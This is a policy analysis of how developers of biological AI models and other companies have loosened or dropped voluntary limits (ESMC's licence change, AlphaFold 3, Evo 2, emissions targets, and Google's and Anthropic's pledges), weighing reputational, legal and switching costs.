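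A model must also be a foundation model, which California defines as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A court might doubt that a model of proteins alone is general enough. The duty to publish and follow a framework applies only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Google easily exceeds that sum, but its framework would have to cover AlphaFold 3 only if that model itself met the definition of a frontier model.

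California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the legislature should update these definitions. Restoring the computing threshold of 10²³ operations for biological models would put all four models in the table above it. Small companies and modestly funded institutes still would not have to follow their published safety statements, because the revenue test would exempt them. To bind them, legislators would also have to replace that test, perhaps with one based on what a model can do.

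## What dropping a limit has cost

The law rarely penalises a developer for loosening its own limits, so any downside has to come mainly from lost reputation or the work of making the change. The ESM models are the fullest example because their owner, licence and policy all changed within two years. AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2 are two more cases from biology. Companies in other fields have abandoned many more public promises, and researchers have tracked what happened afterwards in some of those cases.

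### From ESM3 to ESMC

In 2024, EvolutionaryScale limited the downloadable version of ESM3 in several ways. The company left viral data out of training and filtered potentially harmful keywords out of the part of the model that describes a protein's function, according to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. To get the weights, people had to give their name, country and affiliation, describe their intended use and tick a box accepting the non-commercial licence.

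EvolutionaryScale built ESMC soon afterwards. In Benchling's *Behind the Model*, Sal Candido, who worked on both models, said this was about a year and a half before the 2026 release. The company let people download the two smaller versions under its Cambrian licences and kept the largest, with 6 billion weights, on servers.

The team joined Biohub in November 2025. On 27 May 2026, Biohub released the weights of all three sizes of ESMC and of its companion structure-prediction model, ESMFold2. The release page, *A world model of protein biology*, lists them under the MIT licence, which allows nearly any use. Biohub updated its acceptable use policy the same day.

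| | EvolutionaryScale, 2024 | Biohub, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ESMC model | Available only on servers | Anyone may download the weights |
| Licence for downloadable ESMC models | Cambrian licences, non-commercial for the 600M model | MIT for every size |
| Weapons work | The acceptable use policy does not mention it | The policy bans it by name |
| Is the policy part of the licence? | Yes | No |
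| Duty to pass the use restrictions on | Yes | No |

Biohub kept some restrictions. The release page applies the MIT licence to the new models and sends ESM3 users to separate instructions. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), published the same month, still described ESM3's licences as a mix of non-commercial and permissive terms, with the medium and large versions available only through an API. Biohub also filters requests on its own platform.

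The old ESMC licences now have little effect even on people who accepted them. A laboratory that downloaded the 600M model in 2024 for non-commercial use can download it again under the MIT licence and use the new copy to develop a drug.

### A request beside an MIT licence

On the release page, Biohub asks users to "follow our Acceptable Use Policy when using the model." The licence section immediately after this request mentions only the MIT licence.

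That licence lets anyone who obtains a copy of the software use, change, share and sell it "without restriction" if they keep the copyright and permission notices in any copies they share. It therefore doesn't require users to follow Biohub's ban on weapons research, which is only a request unless they have separately agreed to the policy.

Someone who only downloads the ESMC weights probably hasn't agreed to Biohub's policy. ESM3's download form had a box to tick, a kind of acceptance that US courts readily enforce. Biohub's instructions for running ESMC mention a login to Hugging Face, which hosts the files, but no step for accepting the policy. The word "please" also makes the sentence look like a request.

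Biohub could argue that its policy covers downloaded copies of the model. Under the policy, any use of Biohub's "Services" counts as agreement, and the opening sentences appear to include models and datasets among those services. The download page, Biohub's *ESMC*, is worded more firmly than the release page and includes an instruction not to use the model for anything the policy prohibits. A scientist with an account on Biohub's platform has probably accepted the policy there, and Biohub could argue that her acceptance covers the copy on her own computer.

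She could answer that the licence attached to that copy allows unrestricted use, and courts often read unclear standard terms against whoever wrote them. Even if Biohub won, the only penalty its policy names is suspension or loss of access to its services, which she doesn't need to run a downloaded model.

Any contract would also be hard to extend beyond the first user. Tamarind Bio, a company that runs biology models for its customers, offered ESMC and ESMFold2 through its website and API from the day of their release, according to its *ESMFold2 and ESM-C*. The MIT licence requires Tamarind to keep the notices when it shares copies, but doesn't require it to pass on Biohub's policy or install Biohub's filters. EvolutionaryScale's 2024 licences made the policy part of the licence and required users to pass the licence on, which addressed this problem at least on paper.

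Biohub's rules for users have therefore become more explicit about weapons but now bind fewer of the people who run the models. Biohub could have lifted the commercial restrictions and kept the ban by choosing a Responsible AI Licence. That would have made the models less convenient to combine with open-source software and had the weaknesses in court that Henderson and Lemley describe, but it would have left no doubt that Biohub intended the ban to be a licence term.

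### The risk tests and the viral data

Biohub gives a fairly detailed account of how it decided to release the weights. Its safety team assessed each part of the release, including the system for designing binders, and considered comparable open models that already existed. Biohub put the details of its misuse tests in an appendix to the scientific paper.

In *Five Things*, the biosecurity newsletter mattsbiodefense (2026) said the paper spent one page on biosecurity. The main result was that the model predicted mutation sites in viral proteins no better than earlier models. The newsletter put the word "safe" in quotation marks and noted that the paper gave no details of particular safeguards.

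Comparing a new model with earlier ones is a reasonable way to judge its release, because withholding it protects very little if anyone can already download a model that does the same thing. Google DeepMind used similar reasoning for AlphaFold 3. However, the baseline moves with every release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test can't detect improvements smaller than 10%, and that each of ten successive models is 5% better than the last. All ten would pass, but the tenth would be about 63% better than the model the first was compared with (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

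The mutation test also covers only one ability, while the main advance in this release was designing proteins that bind to chosen targets. Biohub assessed the binder design system, so the appendix may cover it better than the newsletter's short summary suggests. A test of the model as released would still miss abilities that users can add by fine-tuning. The download page includes code for fine-tuning ESMC, which is useful for ordinary research and would work equally well on viral proteins.

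It is less clear whether Biohub kept ESM3's limit on viral data. mattsbiodefense presumed that the developers had again filtered out proteins related to pathogens. But the download page lists three large sources of training sequences, UniRef, MGnify and the Joint Genome Institute, without mentioning any removals. UniRef includes viral proteins unless someone removes them. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026), which compared several ESM models, described viral data as absent from the open ESM3's training data and present but strongly underrepresented in the other models' training data.

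If ESMC was trained on viral proteins, it may differ less from the open ESM3 than that suggests. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* found that the open ESM3 and the other ESM models all placed viral proteins in a region apart from cellular ones, whether or not their training data included any. It also cited recent tests in which models that use only sequences were less reliable on viral proteins than on standard benchmarks. But EvolutionaryScale had found that excluding viral data made ESM3 worse at tasks involving viruses, so the data evidently matter for some purposes.

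If the team did not apply ESM3's data filter to ESMC, it broke no promise, and nobody outside had a clear reason to ask.

### A reasoned revision or an unnoticed lapse

On a favourable reading, Biohub reconsidered its limits openly and for good reasons. It had a safety team, which EvolutionaryScale's framework had not specifically promised, and it published its test results in a paper. Stanford FSI's *Biosecurity in an Age of AI* (2026) lists Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University and one of the paper's co-authors, as Biohub's Director of Frontier Safety. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), she said that developers had no expert-backed guidance on which data are dangerous, so some made their "best guess" and voluntarily left out viral data. Developers should be free to revise such guesses as they learn more.

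Most of the restrictions Biohub dropped also had little to do with biosecurity. EvolutionaryScale needed its bans on commercial use and drug discovery because it sold access to drug companies. Biohub doesn't need them because it is a charity that wants scientists everywhere to use its models.

The less favourable reading is that the ban on dangerous use disappeared along with the commercial terms, without explanation. Biohub's press release stressed openness throughout but didn't mention biosecurity or the earlier licences. The release page gives risk assessment as the basis for publishing the weights, but doesn't explain why the acceptable use policy, once part of the licence, is now only a request alongside it.

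The public reaction suggests that few people noticed the change of licence. Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026) emphasised Biohub's claim that the system could compress years of research into hours or days. Latent Space's *ESM*, the page for a podcast interview with the head of the ESM team, mentioned the MIT licence but did not compare it with the old terms. Tamarind welcomed a "fully open-source" release. Even mattsbiodefense, the most sceptical of the four, thought it understandable that Biohub would keep its safeguards private.

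Some researchers object to releases of this kind in general. A 2025 paper, *Position*, argued that developers should give high-risk biological models only to trusted researchers and institutions. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argued for stricter duties even on ESM3, and focused on the open version because it was the easiest for a malicious user to copy. Neither paper responded to the new licence. A lack of public complaint is weak evidence that biosecurity specialists approved, since they may have objected privately or not compared the two licences.

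Each reading seems right about a different limit. Biohub published its reasons for releasing the weights, whether or not its tests were good enough. It dropped the contractual ban quietly, perhaps without anyone seeing this as a biosecurity decision. A sentence in the release notes saying that the policy was no longer part of the licence, and why, would have made that change a public revision too.

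### AlphaFold 3 became more open in stages

Google DeepMind launched AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 as a website for non-commercial research. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reported that users could make ten predictions a day and couldn't model how proteins bind to potential drugs. After scientists protested that the code was missing, the company promised to release the model within six months. It published the code in November, offered the weights to approved non-commercial users, and raised the website's daily limit to 20 predictions.

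Google DeepMind first released the AlphaFold 3 code under a Creative Commons licence, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind open sources AlphaFold 3*. By June 2026, it had moved the code to Apache 2.0, without giving a reason on the code page. The terms for the weights remained strict.

DeepMind cited the commercial interests of its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, as its reason for limiting access to AlphaFold 3, so the limit should not be counted as a biosecurity measure that gave way under pressure. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion article from a society of American biochemists, pointed out that DeepMind had never explicitly given biosecurity as its reason. DeepMind did cite safety for AlphaMissense, its model for interpreting genetic mutations, when it withheld parts of the model to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications".

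Releasing the weights weakened one biosecurity measure, the trial filter for viral proteins on Google DeepMind's website. Approved users can now run the model on their own machines, where the filter does not apply. Google still knows who those users are, so the release weakened the filter less than open weights would have.

Loosening the limits seems not to have hurt Google DeepMind's reputation, because its critics had wanted it to loosen them further. The company kept control of the weights, which drug companies would need in order to run the model without training their own. Google would lose by giving up that control, so the fact that it hasn't is little evidence of how well its biosecurity limits would hold.

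### Evo 2's exclusion has not faced a hard test

Arc Institute still excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi when *Nature* published the Evo 2 paper in March 2026, after a year of outside attention and peer review. It gave safety as the reason, as it had in the February 2025 preprint.

But Arc had already trained Evo 2 and was publishing a paper about it. To drop the exclusion, it would have had to retrain or fine-tune the model and then repeat many of the experiments, so the switching cost (S in the exit-cost condition) was high.

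Arc also had little to gain by dropping the exclusion. Its researchers used Evo 2 to design viruses that infect only bacteria, which might one day treat resistant infections, and 16 of the 285 designs worked. Other groups used the model to study the genetics of Alzheimer's disease, farm animals and how genomes fold in three dimensions. None of these projects needed viruses that infect humans. By the time of publication, people had downloaded the model from GitHub more than 88,000 times, so the exclusion had evidently not kept users away.

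The next Evo model will be a better test of whether Arc keeps excluding certain viral genomes, which it has not promised to do. Including those genomes adds very little to the cost of training a model from scratch, so most of the cost of dropping the exclusion disappears. Arc could also gain more from including them if a rival's model becomes popular for vaccine work.

### Company emissions targets

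These three cases are too few to show what usually happens when an organisation abandons a voluntary limit, but corporate climate targets provide a much larger sample. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had set targets for cutting carbon emissions by 2020. Of these, 88 (9%) missed their targets and another 320 (31%) had targets that disappeared.

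One of the targets that disappeared was set by the Finnish airline Finnair. By 2020, it was missing from the company's financial statements, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Finnair had replaced it with two new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

Jiang and colleagues found that the media had covered only three of the 88 failures. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, a summary of the study from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports no significant reaction in the companies' share returns or trading volumes. The failures also had no significant negative effect on shareholder proposals, the tone of media coverage or the companies' environmental scores. However, *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target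 outcomes* found that media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved when companies announced the targets.

The exit-cost condition shows how much a low chance of notice matters. If we use media coverage as a rough measure of d, it was 3 ÷ 88, or about 0.034. With the invented values from the earlier table (R = 4, S = 0.5 and no legal loss), the exit cost is:

0.034 × 4 + 0.5 ≈ 0.64

A company that gains 5 by missing its target would miss it. Reputation alone would prevent this only if R were about 132, which is 33 times the value in the table. This estimate of d is probably too low, because investors and customers can read a company's reports even if no newspaper covers them.

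Failure may have lowered share prices despite the finding of "no significant reaction". With only 88 failures, a small effect would be hard to detect, and investors might have seen a failure coming years earlier, when the price would have adjusted. But the companies didn't suffer a penalty obvious enough to frighten others into keeping their word.

Biosecurity limits could work better than emissions targets in one respect, because protein designers are a small community who read one another's papers closely. They should work less well in other respects, because an emissions target has a number and a date, and many companies publish their emissions every year, while a developer that promises to "develop mitigations where necessary" has set no date on which anyone could say it had failed.

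### Google's weapons pledge and Anthropic's pause pledge

Two large AI companies have publicly dropped prominent promises. Google published AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons. In February 2025, Google replaced them with a version without this list. In a Google blog post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development.

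Newspapers reported the change to Google's principles at once, and human rights organisations criticised it. But it gave nobody an obvious legal claim, because the principles were a statement to the world at large. We also can't tell from it how investors valued the pledge, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, published its quarterly results on the same day.

Anthropic's promise was closer to a biosecurity limit. Its Responsible Scaling Policy covered dangers including help with biological weapons, and it committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps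 and risk reports.

This is a clear example of G, the gain from dropping a limit, rising after a company has made its promise. A pause hurts a company more when several rivals are close behind, because they can win customers and set the pace of development while it waits. A pause may also do less for safety if those rivals continue with similar models, which is the best argument for the revision. But the old pledge would have mattered most under that kind of pressure.

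Both companies chose when to drop their limits and gave reasons. Neither had arranged for an outside body to approve the decision, so critics could dispute the reasons but couldn't block the decision.

### Which costs were large

The table's estimates for each part of the exit-cost condition are rough judgements based on public evidence. The estimates of reputational losses are especially uncertain.

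| Case | Gain from dropping the limit (G) | Chance of notice (d) | Legal loss (L) | Reputational loss (R) | Switching cost (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESMC's licence terms | High: wider use, and no sales to protect | High for the new licence, low for the lost ban | None apparent | Low | Close to zero |
| AlphaFold 3's code restrictions | Moderate: answered critics | High | None | None, and probably a benefit | Low |
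| Evo 2's data exclusion (kept) | Low so far | High, since the data are public | None apparent | Moderate | High for Evo 2, low for a successor |
| Emissions targets | Varied: avoided the cost of cuts | Very low | Usually none | Too small for the study to detect | Varied |
| Google's weapons pledge | Access to defence work | Close to 1 | None apparent | Moderate | Close to zero |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | High: no need to stop while rivals continue | Close to 1 | None apparent | Moderate | Low |

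None of these companies faced large legal losses, because they had either kept the right to change their terms or made promises that gave nobody a clear claim. Reputation mattered somewhat for Google and Anthropic, whose promises were famous, but not enough to make them keep those promises.

Only Evo 2's limit, which was built into the model, was hard to drop. This suggests that built-in limits are harder to drop than those written in a licence or a policy, at least until the developer trains its next model. ESMC fits this pattern, since Biohub could replace its licence without changing the model, which the team had finished long before.

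Evo 2 is also the only case in which the developer kept its limit in full, and it had both a low G and a high S. We can't tell from one example which mattered more.

### Announced and quiet abandonment

A company that announces it is dropping a limit has to defend its reasons publicly. Funders can withdraw, and legislators can decide that voluntary promises are no longer enough. If it removes the limit quietly, it avoids that argument unless somebody compares the old text with the new. It may then also be accused of hiding the change.

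The emissions study suggests that companies, when they have a choice, prefer to let a target disappear rather than fail it. Of the 408 targets that failed or disappeared, 78% disappeared. Google and Anthropic didn't really have that choice, because journalists and campaigners were watching the documents they changed. Most developers of biological models get far less attention.

Biohub's change falls between the two. Biohub announced the new licence prominently, so anyone could see what users had gained, but only readers who knew the old licence could see that a ban on dangerous use was no longer binding. AlphaFold 3's change to Apache 2.0 was similar, though it removed no important biosecurity term.

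In several of these cases, the organisation replaced the old commitment. Finnair set later targets, Biohub wrote a more explicit policy, and Anthropic introduced roadmaps and risk reports. A replacement may be a real improvement, but it also makes the loss harder to see, because the organisation can truthfully describe what it has added. It is more useful to compare what the old and new versions would each stop the organisation from doing. EvolutionaryScale's old licence did little to restrain the company, which could always change the terms, and Biohub's new policy does no more to restrain Biohub.

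The known cases probably exaggerate how heavily developers are usually penalised for dropping a limit. Outsiders hear about the reversals that somebody announced or a journalist discovered, which are the ones most likely to draw criticism. If a small laboratory stops filtering its training data and doesn't mention it, no one will record the decision or penalise it. A public register that stored dated copies of developers' licences, policies and data statements, and flagged each deletion, could make such changes easier to find at little expense. Developers would still face a penalty only if someone cared about the changes.
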